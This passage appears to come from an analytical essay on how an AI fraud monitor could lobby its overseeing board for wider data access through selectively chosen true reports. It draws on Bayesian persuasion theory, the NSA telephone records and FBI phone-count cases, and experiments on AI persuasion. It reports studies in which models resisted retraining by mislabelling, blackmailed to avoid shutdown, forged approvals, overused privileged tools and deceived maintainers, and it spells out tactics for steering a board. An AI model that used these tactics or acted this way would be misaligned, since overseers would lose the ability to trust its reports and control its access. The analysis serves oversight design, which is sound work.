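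The software developer Theo Browne built a benchmark, SnitchBench, to test other models in the same kind of scenario. Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*, takes the results as evidence that the behaviour is less peculiar to Claude than people had assumed. The behaviour was rare in one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, where an AI company publicly overstated the safety of its product. Thirteen models, with 20 runs each, sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs, and no model did so in more than 3. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was concealing a payment to himself. It helped him alter the records in some runs, and in one it warned investors after he had told it to stop.

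A bank monitor would be more likely to influence the board through the documents it is supposed to write. *Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case of this kind. A model is asked to improve a funding email for a company based in Myanmar, and finds a legal file showing that the main client uses the product for mass surveillance and targeting. In some runs, the model adds warnings for investors to the email. In others, it refuses the task or improves the email as asked.

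Lynch and colleagues' experiments with AI judges come closer to monitoring. The judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, and labelled each one as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When they used the same transcripts but said the "compliant" label would help train out refusals, the error rate fell to 16.7%.

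GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the original wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1.1%. These rates don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers had picked refusals involving surveillance and AI welfare, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Some Claude judges kept mislabelling even when they had a formal option to decline to answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of calls. These judges let the expected use of a finding change the label they gave. A monitor that altered its weekly report for the same reason would have moved from expressing sincere concern to lobbying.

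Anthropic's system card also contains a small piece of evidence to the contrary. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to summarise mixtures of 30 articles and posts for and against AI, to see whether it favoured the positive ones. It mentioned both kinds equally often.

Some people want AI systems to report more misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that monitors and other internal AI systems will see evidence of it, and that developers could probably train them to investigate and report it when appropriate. A bank that accepted this argument would still need to know whether a report about missed frauds matched the strength of the evidence or was slanted to get the monitor access to more data.

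### Models and their own access

None of these studies shows a monitor seeking a wider mandate, and in most of them the model had no reason to, because it already had the relevant data. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude could read all of a fictional company's emails. Willison quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as an "email oversight agent", a role very like a monitor's. Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down rather than to gain more access. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

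One of Lynch and colleagues' transcripts does involve a model's own permissions. Gemini, working as a security agent, read messages about a review that might restrict its autonomy. It then deployed unauthorised procedures, forged a manager's approval, and deleted files after learning that unauthorised changes could cost it write access. This is a single simulated case, and the agent used forgery to protect access it already had. It did not persuade anyone to grant it more.

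*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents use more access than a task requires. Each of its 544 simulated tasks could be completed with any of six tools, three narrow and three broader. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in over 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. Temporary failures such as connection errors made agents more likely to use a broader tool. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 tasks, but used one after trying two narrow tools in 35 tasks.

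*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and found that showing each tool's privilege level cut unnecessary use of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. Because the agents were choosing among tools they already had, and a simple label changed their behaviour considerably, their unnecessary use of broader tools looks more like carelessness about privilege than a drive to acquire it.

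*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises developers to plan for the risk that highly capable AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions. Researchers could test for this directly by adapting the judge experiment to the bank. They would give a monitor the same payment records each time, vary only whether future access to messages would improve its score, and compare what it told the board about the missing data.

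## How accurate reports can persuade a principal to widen the mandate

In that experiment, a monitor could be lobbying even if everything it told the board was true. Suppose the bank's monitor misses 40 frauds in a quarter. Customers' messages would have exposed 20 of them, and a cheaper check on payments would have exposed 15 of those 20. If the monitor knowingly tells the board that messages would have exposed 35, it is lying. If it reports 35 because its program counted some cases twice, it has made an error. If it reports all the figures correctly, it is giving honest advice, even if it recommends access to messages. But it is lobbying if it describes the 20 cases and leaves out the cheaper check because mentioning it would make the board less likely to grant access.

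A monitor's honest advice and its lobbying can both be accurate and both favour a wider mandate. When it advises honestly, it selects the facts that bear on the decision, whereas when it lobbies, it selects those that push the decision one way. Alonso and Câmara (2016) similarly note, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, that people can influence decision makers by changing the information available to them, for instance by choosing which experiments to run. An auditor can find a lie or an error by comparing the report with the records, but a selection of true facts does not contradict those records.

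### The means of lobbying

The weekly report is limited to 500 words, so the monitor has to choose which cases to describe. If it has room for five of the 40 missed frauds, it can choose all five from the 20 that messages would have exposed. A random choice would produce such a list about one time in 42.

The monitor may also set the score above which a payment triggers an alert, and either a high or a low threshold gives it an argument for access to messages. With a high threshold, it misses more frauds and can report that reading messages would have exposed some of them. With a low threshold, it raises more alerts that investigators cannot settle from payments alone. For example, if its false-alarm rate rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, it flags about 20,000 innocent customers instead of 10,000, and can truthfully say that reading messages would clear many of them quickly.

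Near misses give the monitor even more choice about what to report, because they usually have several causes. If the bank stopped a large theft an hour before the money left the country, the monitor could write that access to messages would have revealed the plan a week earlier, and leave out that a clerk had ignored an alert about the same account for a month. The board would then see a reason to give the monitor more data, when knowing about the alert might have persuaded it to train clerks better instead.

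A monitor can widen its mandate gradually by requesting exceptions. It might first ask to read one suspect's messages in a case where refusing would be hard, such as when a thief is emptying pensioners' accounts. After the board has granted ten such requests, the monitor can point out that the board always agrees and propose a standing rule to save time. The board will then compare the next request with the standing rule instead of the original mandate.

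### Persuading a rational board

Selective evidence can persuade even a board that reasons perfectly and knows what the monitor is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must report its full outcome honestly to a judge. The numbers in that example also apply to the bank.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 0.3 probability that widening the mandate is warranted, and will widen it if that probability reaches 0.5, because it considers an unwarranted widening and a mistaken refusal equally bad. The monitor benefits whenever the board widens the mandate. The board would never widen it without a report, and would widen it 30% of the time if a report settled the question.

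The monitor can do better by choosing a less informative test. It might report each quarter on whether at least five investigations stalled for lack of messages. Suppose the answer is always yes when widening is warranted, and is also yes with probability 3/7 when it isn't. Then

P(yes) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

P(warranted | yes) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

P(warranted | no) = 0.

The test returns "yes" 60% of the time, and each "yes" makes the board just confident enough to widen the mandate. The board does so even though it knows that widening is warranted only 30% of the time, how the test works and why the monitor chose it. It has no better response, because after a "yes", widening and refusing are equally likely to be mistakes.

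If the test returns "yes" with probability q when widening is unwarranted, the board's belief after a "yes" is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). This falls below 0.5 once q exceeds 3/7, so 3/7 is the highest q at which a "yes" still persuades the board. More generally, a rational board's beliefs after the report must average out to its belief before it. If the board starts at p and widens the mandate only at t or above, where t is greater than p, the monitor can succeed at most a fraction p/t of the time. A board that considered an unwarranted widening nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal would have a threshold of 0.9, and the monitor could succeed at most a third of the time.

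This depends on the monitor committing to its test. If only three investigations stalled this quarter, a monitor that could change the test afterwards would switch to one that gave a "yes". A board that expected this would learn nothing from a "yes" and would stay at 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the sender chooses the test openly and cannot distort or conceal the result. Their real examples include prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone.

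A cryptographic commitment could supply what Kamenica and Gentzkow's strategy needs, though they do not discuss cryptography. The bank's published hash and weekly proofs already tie every report to one fixed model. If the board also knows from testing how the model behaves, it can trust a "yes" to mean exactly what the reporting policy implies. The tools that stop the operator from tampering with the monitor would then also make the monitor's selective reports more credible.

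Selection in training could also move a model towards such a policy without the monitor working out the mathematics.

### Limits on this kind of persuasion

A rational board that knows the monitor's policy is, on average, no worse off with a report than without one, because it can ignore the report. In the example, the board decides correctly 70% of the time either way. But the report changes the kind of mistake it makes, from only refusing access that was warranted to only granting access that wasn't. The board may consider these mistakes equally bad, but customers would probably object more to having the monitor read their messages unnecessarily.

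The guarantee also fails if the board misunderstands the policy. Suppose the board believes that the monitor says yes only when widening is warranted, but the monitor always says yes. The board will then widen the mandate every time and be right only 30% of the time. A commitment hides the model's weights, so the board can't learn from it what policy the model follows. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms those who receive it, limited rationality may be involved. Their theorem doesn't show how well AI models persuade real people, which is an empirical question.

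Other evidence helps the board a great deal, because a "yes" from the monitor leaves it undecided. Suppose the board commissions an independent check that is right 80% of the time, and after a "yes" widens the mandate only if the check agrees. The board then makes the right decision 88% of the time overall, and the monitor gets the wider mandate 30% of the time instead of 60%.

A monitor that anticipated the check would change its own test. Its best test would raise the board's probability to 0.8 one time in six, high enough for the board to widen the mandate even after an unfavourable check. Otherwise the test would leave the probability at 0.2, where a favourable check would be just enough to persuade the board. Overall, the board would widen the mandate about 43% of the time. With the check alone and no report from the monitor, it would do so 38% of the time, so the monitor's reporting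 would add only about five percentage points.

The monitor also gains because the board must say yes or no. If the board could instead grant access to any share of suspicious accounts, and set that share equal to its belief, the expected share would be 30% whatever test the monitor chose. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician sets policy on a continuous scale, and a lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely their preferences match. Since industries do commission biased studies, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that either these studies are aimed at people who are not fully rational or some other assumption of the example fails in practice.

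Silence can also count against the monitor. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) describes unravelling, an effect two economists set out in 1981. People with the best records disclose them, which makes everyone else look worse. The next best then disclose theirs, and this continues until silence looks suspicious. Similarly, if the board knew that the monitor had looked for cheaper alternatives to reading messages, it could treat a report that omitted the result as evidence against the request.

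This protection works only if the board knows what the monitor examined. Kamenica (2019) reports that a sender that publicly chooses how much to learn, and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal, does exactly as well as it would with full commitment. But the bank's monitor searches ten million encrypted accounts out of the board's sight. Nobody can infer anything from a missing analysis unless the board requires the monitor to list the analyses it ran.

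### Claims for the telephone records programme

Human agencies also ask their overseers for data, and one inquiry had enough access to check the agencies' claims in detail. The US National Security Agency collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, but not the content of the calls, and kept the records for five years. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism events in which either this programme or a separate one aimed at foreigners' communications had "contributed to a success story".

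The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency with access to classified material, examined these claims in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It found that only 12 of the 54 events involved the telephone records. In five of the 12, the records helped investigators rule out an American connection to a foreign plot. In most of the others, they repeated or confirmed what the FBI had learned by other means. The board identified no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

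The thwarted 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway was one of the most often cited successes. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails. The telephone records added one previously unknown number, which belonged to a conspirator the FBI had already identified. He remained free for months afterwards. In the strongest case, the records led the FBI to a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, the FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to other open investigations.

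"Contributed to" was arguably true in all of these cases. But the phrase leaves open whether investigators would have got the same result without the records, which mattered most for deciding whether the agency needed everyone's calls. The figure of 54 also combined two programmes with different mandates.

Officials also cited the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who had telephoned an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA heard the calls but did not know where he was. Officials argued that bulk records could have shown his location, and the executive branch used the case in applications to the surveillance court and in papers urging Congress to extend the law. The PCLOB blamed the failure to find him on agencies not sharing information. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States but did not tell the FBI or put him on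 a watchlist. The NSA also knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to that number alone.

The surveillance court heard only from the government, so it lacked the independent evidence that helped the bank's board in the example. Former judges told the PCLOB that this was fine for individual warrants, but that hearing opposing views would greatly improve their decisions about new programmes.

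The PCLOB saw no evidence that the officials involved acted in bad faith, and most of the claims defended a mandate the agency already had. The case is still good evidence that accurate success stories can make the need for data seem much greater than it is, and that correcting this impression may take a leak and an inquiry with access to secret files.

Some officials also argued that the programme, like a burglar alarm or fire insurance, was valuable even if it had never been needed. No record of past results could refute that argument. The PCLOB replied that the programme had given no advance notice of three attempted attacks, including the subway plot, and saw little reason to expect it to do better in future. The bank's monitor could use the officials' argument to justify reading messages, and the board would need to estimate how often doing so would help.

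### The FBI's locked phones

An honest mistake can have the same effect as lobbying. For about seven months in 2017 and 2018, the FBI told Congress and the public that encryption or other locks had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. It used the figure to argue that manufacturers should help investigators get into them. According to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018), the counting method, introduced in April 2016, drew on three databases and counted some devices more than once. The Washington Post put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000.

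Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018) traces the FBI's count of uncracked devices from about 880 in November 2016 to 3,000 some six months later and more than 6,000 within another five months. That growth could have prompted someone to check how the devices were counted. An agency asking for more access has less reason to question a number that supports its request than one that undermines it, so errors in its favour may go uncorrected for longer even if they are no more common than errors against it.

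CyberScoop's *Encryption advocates rip FBI over inflated encrypted device statistics* reports that Senator Ron Wyden accused the FBI of having "repeatedly misled" the public and lawmakers. The FBI blamed programming errors, and the available evidence supports a miscount more clearly than deliberate inflation. The FBI had known about the problem for about a month before acknowledging it publicly. It maintained its request after the figure proved wrong, saying in a statement quoted by National Review that locked devices remained "a serious problem" and that it would keep pursuing a solution.

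A cryptographic proof would not have caught this error, because it would have shown only that the counting program ran correctly on the three databases, even though the program double-counted. Someone would still have had to notice that the program counted database entries when the public debate was about phones.

### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purposes people originally accepted it for. It can happen without lobbying, because each extension may look sensible by itself, but lobbying can speed it up by supplying reasons for the extensions.

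The telephone records programme shows how an exception can become a baseline. According to the PCLOB, the NSA began bulk collection soon after the attacks of September 2001, under presidential authorisations that each lasted 30 to 45 days. In 2004 the surveillance court approved bulk collection of internet metadata under a different legal provision. The government relied heavily on that decision's reasoning in 2006, when it applied to put the telephone programme under the court's authority. The court then renewed its approval about every 90 days, but did not explain the programme's legal basis in an opinion until August 2013.

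Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 without amending it, and one argument for the programme's legality was that Congress had accepted the government's reading of the law by doing so. The PCLOB rejected this argument, partly because accepting it would weaken the public's ability to know what the law is. The programme began as an emergency measure and lasted more than a decade despite short renewal periods and an expiry date, two common rules for controlling a mandate.

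*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, by Alston and Carugati, offers an explanation for this kind of drift. Courts and legislatures make mistakes in both directions, but those that let the state see more tend to persist, while those that protect privacy are easier to undo. The bank could have the same problem. If the board wrongly refuses access to messages, frauds continue and the monitor can raise them in its next report, but its reports need not show what customers lose when the board wrongly grants access. In the persuasion example, ten separate proposals would lead the board to widen the mandate six times on average. Three of those changes would be unwarranted, and all three could remain in force if nobody reviewed them.

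But mandates do sometimes get narrower. Until 1978, American presidents authorised national security wiretaps on their own authority. Congress then responded to concerns about abuse by creating the surveillance court and a warrant procedure. The bulk telephone programme also ended. The digital rights group EFF noted in early 2015 that the government had not yet closed it, a year after the PCLOB recommended doing so. That June, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 later in the year. Amsterdam's decision to drop SlimmeCheck is a smaller example.

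Function creep is therefore a tendency, but it is not inevitable. Snowden's leak in the telephone case and the city's evaluation in the Amsterdam case gave people evidence that ordinary reports had not. A narrower mandate may not last, however. The court that Congress created in 1978 to restrain surveillance later approved bulk collection.

### Telling an honest request from lobbying

The bank's board may receive an entirely justified request for messages. Refusing every request for messages would prevent this form of lobbying, but it would harm fraud victims. The board therefore has a reason to try to distinguish justified requests from lobbying.

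A single report won't show whether a monitor is lobbying or honest, and even a long record can mislead. The lobbying monitor in the persuasion example might seem honest because it says no to wider access 40% of the time, and widening is unwarranted whenever it does. It is also well calibrated. A "yes" means widening has a one-half probability of being warranted, and half of the widenings that follow turn out to be warranted. An honest monitor with weak evidence could produce exactly the same record.

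Developers could learn more by testing the monitor before deployment, giving it the same data each time while varying how much evidence a simulated board demands. If the board requires at least a 0.5 probability that widening the mandate is warranted, the best lobbying policy produces a yes in three out of seven unwarranted cases. At a threshold of 0.9, the figure falls to one in 21. A monitor that chose its evidence without regard to the board's decision would have no reason to change in this way. However, a model that recognised the test might behave differently, and an honest adviser might also give a sceptical board more thorough evidence.

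Auditors can also ask whether the monitor skipped a more informative test that it could easily have run. In the example, it reported whether at least five investigations had stalled. With the same records, it might have checked how many of those investigations a better analysis of payments would have resolved. An auditor who can run that analysis can tell the board whether the request is justified without first deciding what motivated it. The PCLOB similarly asked of the 12 cases whether investigators could have got the same results from targeted requests for records.

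## How persuasive AI systems are, and what that implies for overseers

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that decision makers reason perfectly, so only experiments can show how far an AI monitor might sway real people. Researchers have recently run several large ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans publicly before collecting any data.

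### AI against skilled human persuaders

In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then matched them at random with an AI system or a human for a text conversation, without telling them which. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between people who talked to a persuader and the control group, adjusted for starting attitudes.

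The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and were instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary online workers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

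| Human persuaders | Number | Effect relative to control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI average.

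### Speed and length

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

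The researchers also tested the AI when it was limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

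Under this constraint, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If this holds more widely, a monitor that told only the truth would lose little persuasive power.

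However, the number of claims may not be the cause. The constraint changed both length and speed, and a long, instant reply may also leave people less time to think of objections. Even under the constraint, the AI matched coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, while writing only about 350 words in an average conversation. That is less than the 500 words the bank's monitor may put in a weekly report, but the AI could reply to each person's objections, which a written report can't.

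### Donations and later attitudes

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did as well as what they said. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that could get someone fired.

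In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

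This fading may do little to protect the bank. A monitor only has to keep the board persuaded until the vote, and a wider mandate, once approved, stays in force after the members' enthusiasm has gone.

### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points relative to a placebo, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement in an earlier study. The advertisements lasted at most a minute, whereas the AI typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may reflect longer exposure.

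In the second experiment, newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The models ranked in the same order on both issues, although the overall estimates are imprecise.

Chen and colleagues also told the models to provide information, the instruction that Hackenburg's earlier work had found most effective. This seemed to help Claude slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, persuasion was strongly associated with urging people to take a specific action, but had no clear association with citing sources and numbers. This analysis is also only correlational, but it casts doubt on the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. A board that watched only for reports full of statistics could miss whatever made its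 own monitor most persuasive.

### Advice on decisions

A board has to make decisions, and an AI can change people's decisions without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile either whether someone earned more than a set amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

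None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate. The neutral ones led people to follow the AI more often. Across the explanation groups, much of the increase in reliance seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the right answer after every decision. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, and people seemed to agree with the AI less often than when they saw the neutral ones.

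Explanations were much more useful in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with an AI explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. They also overcame 47.5% of the AI's errors with an explanation, compared with 27.5% without one. One likely reason is that readers can check an LSAT explanation against the question, but cannot confirm from a profile whether a student passed. The bank's board is closer to the position of someone reading a profile, because it cannot look at the accounts behind a report.

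Slanted advice can still do some good. Conlon and Schwardmann studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and support what they already think, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in about two-thirds of cases, discussed the decision with a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

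Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with a chatbot than without one. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. The standard chatbot also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Instructing the chatbot to be more supportive removed most of the convergence, but did not leave people further apart than with no chatbot.

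This chatbot slanted its arguments towards each user's own view, whereas a lobbying monitor would slant them towards the same conclusion for everyone. But the experiment shows that slanted advice can leave people better informed than no advice. So an auditor who finds a slant in the monitor's reports has not yet shown that the reports make the board's decisions worse.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to lobbying, an AI adviser with a hidden goal. Each of 120 people made decisions in four scenarios, two of them with an adversarial adviser. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to all the files in the participant's home directory. In another, an adviser pushed a bold business strategy for a board meeting although the data suggested that a safer one might pay better. Without protection, people made the choice that served the adviser's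 hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some would presumably have done so anyway, but no group decided without an AI adviser, so the study didn't measure how many.

### Warnings and second opinions

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that such systems may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

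In the second experiment, some participants were also told which way the AI would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and in the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The bank could easily print a warning above every report. But participants in the trial read their warning once, just before a single conversation, and a board that saw the same sentence every week might stop noticing it. The trial also doesn't show whether a warning would make people dismiss honest advice, because all the AI systems in it were trying to persuade.

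Wachowiak and colleagues tested a more active safeguard, a second AI model that followed each conversation and privately advised the participant when it suspected manipulation. This "warden" cut the adversarial adviser's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though it was a weaker model than the adviser. It also reduced honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. When an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder it needed, people with a warden typically offered specific files instead of refusing outright. That would also be a good way for a board to respond to a request for messages.

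A warden can't detect everything, though. If the monitor left the cheaper check on payments out of its report, a warden that read only the report couldn't detect the omission.

### From survey participants to an oversight board

In no known experiment has an AI system tried to persuade serving officials, judges or professional auditors to give it more power. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites related research on how far auditors rely on AI-supported advice from specialists. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested generative AI for failures, and help from AI agents raised the success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. The agents' suggestions introduced the testers to new strategies but could also narrow what they tried next. An AI could steer an audit through such suggestions without arguing with the auditor.

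*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that researchers have acknowledged the danger of AI persuading its overseers but have not studied it systematically. The eight experts surveyed for the paper disagreed sharply about which of five scenarios at AI companies was riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how well AI persuasion would work in each.

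Most of the AI systems in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, while the bank would tell its monitor to inform. This difference probably matters a lot. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points more than models that discussed the same topics naturally. The bank's monitor would be about as persuasive as the instructed systems only if planning, training or sincere concern had the same effect as an instruction.

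In at least one case, a model tried to persuade someone without being asked. Levy and colleagues describe a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts, one of which endorsed the code, and sent emails pressing a maintainer to accept it. People noticed and stopped the attack. However, the model relied on outright deception rather than a selection of true facts.

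A board should know more about its subject than most members of the public. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. Knowledge seems to help, but most of the lead remained among the more knowledgeable group. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the AI moved knowledgeable people overall. The participants were members of the public, so a specialist may know far more than someone at the 75th percentile.

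The board's expertise may not cover the facts that matter most. Its members may know banking law thoroughly but not know how many of last quarter's missed frauds a better analysis of payments would have caught. The monitor has more information about that than they do, whereas people debating the minimum wage can draw on their own experience and on public sources.

Boards also decide as groups, while these experiments measured individual attitudes and choices. Suppose all five members of the bank's board oppose a wider mandate, and each has a 48% chance of changing sides, the rate at which AI converted opponents in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If they decide independently, there is a 46% chance that a majority will approve the change, but only a 2.5% chance that all five will. At the human persuaders' rates of 24% to 34%, the chance of majority approval is between 9% and 22%. Under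 these assumptions, majority voting would widen the AI's advantage over a human lobbyist, while requiring unanimity would stop nearly all attempts by either.

Real board members would not decide independently, because they read the same report and talk to one another. If they always changed their minds together, the chance of approval would be 48% under either rule. Discussion might protect the board if one member spotted what the report left out, or it might spread the monitor's argument to members who had barely read the report.

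Finally, the board would deal with the same monitor for years. If persuasion fades at a steady rate, the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months means about 4% of the effect disappears each week. Weekly reports that each added only 0.6 points would build up to a total effect of about 14 points, slightly more than the effect of a single conversation with an AI in the experiments. This assumes that each report is as effective as the last, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. They also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows.

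## Whether technical design can close influence that runs through human judgment

The bank could design the monitor's outputs to leave little room for persuasion, rather than rely on the board to resist it. The design would have to limit how the outputs can affect the board's decisions while keeping the outputs useful.

### Useful outputs and fixed actions

There is a strong argument that no design can keep a monitor's reports useful to the board while removing the monitor's influence over the board's decisions. Suppose the monitor can send any report y from a set Y, and the board responds with the decision B(y). If B(y) is the same for every report in Y, the reports are useless for that decision. If two reports would lead to different decisions, the monitor can choose between those decisions by choosing which report to send.

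But the board can decide in advance what an alert can lead to. It might rule that an alert leads the trustees to unmask one account and nothing more. Even a hostile monitor could then only choose, for each account, between two actions that the board has approved. It couldn't get access to customers' messages by sending alerts.

A board that works this way delegates a limited choice to the monitor rather than taking its advice. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that deciding how much discretion to give an agent is generally equivalent to deciding how much information to give one. This suggests that fixed actions change the form of the problem without removing it, since the board still has to decide which choices are safe to delegate.

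Fixed actions work for alerts, but changes to the mandate can't be handled by fixed actions or automatic rules. People have to judge those changes, so the bank needs other ways to limit the monitor's influence on their judgment.

### Fixed fields and shorter reports

The bank could replace the 500-word report with a form that has boxes for figures such as the number of alerts, confirmed frauds and missed frauds. The monitor would no longer choose the wording, tone or example cases. It also couldn't urge the board to act, and Chen and colleagues found that such urging was strongly associated with persuasion.

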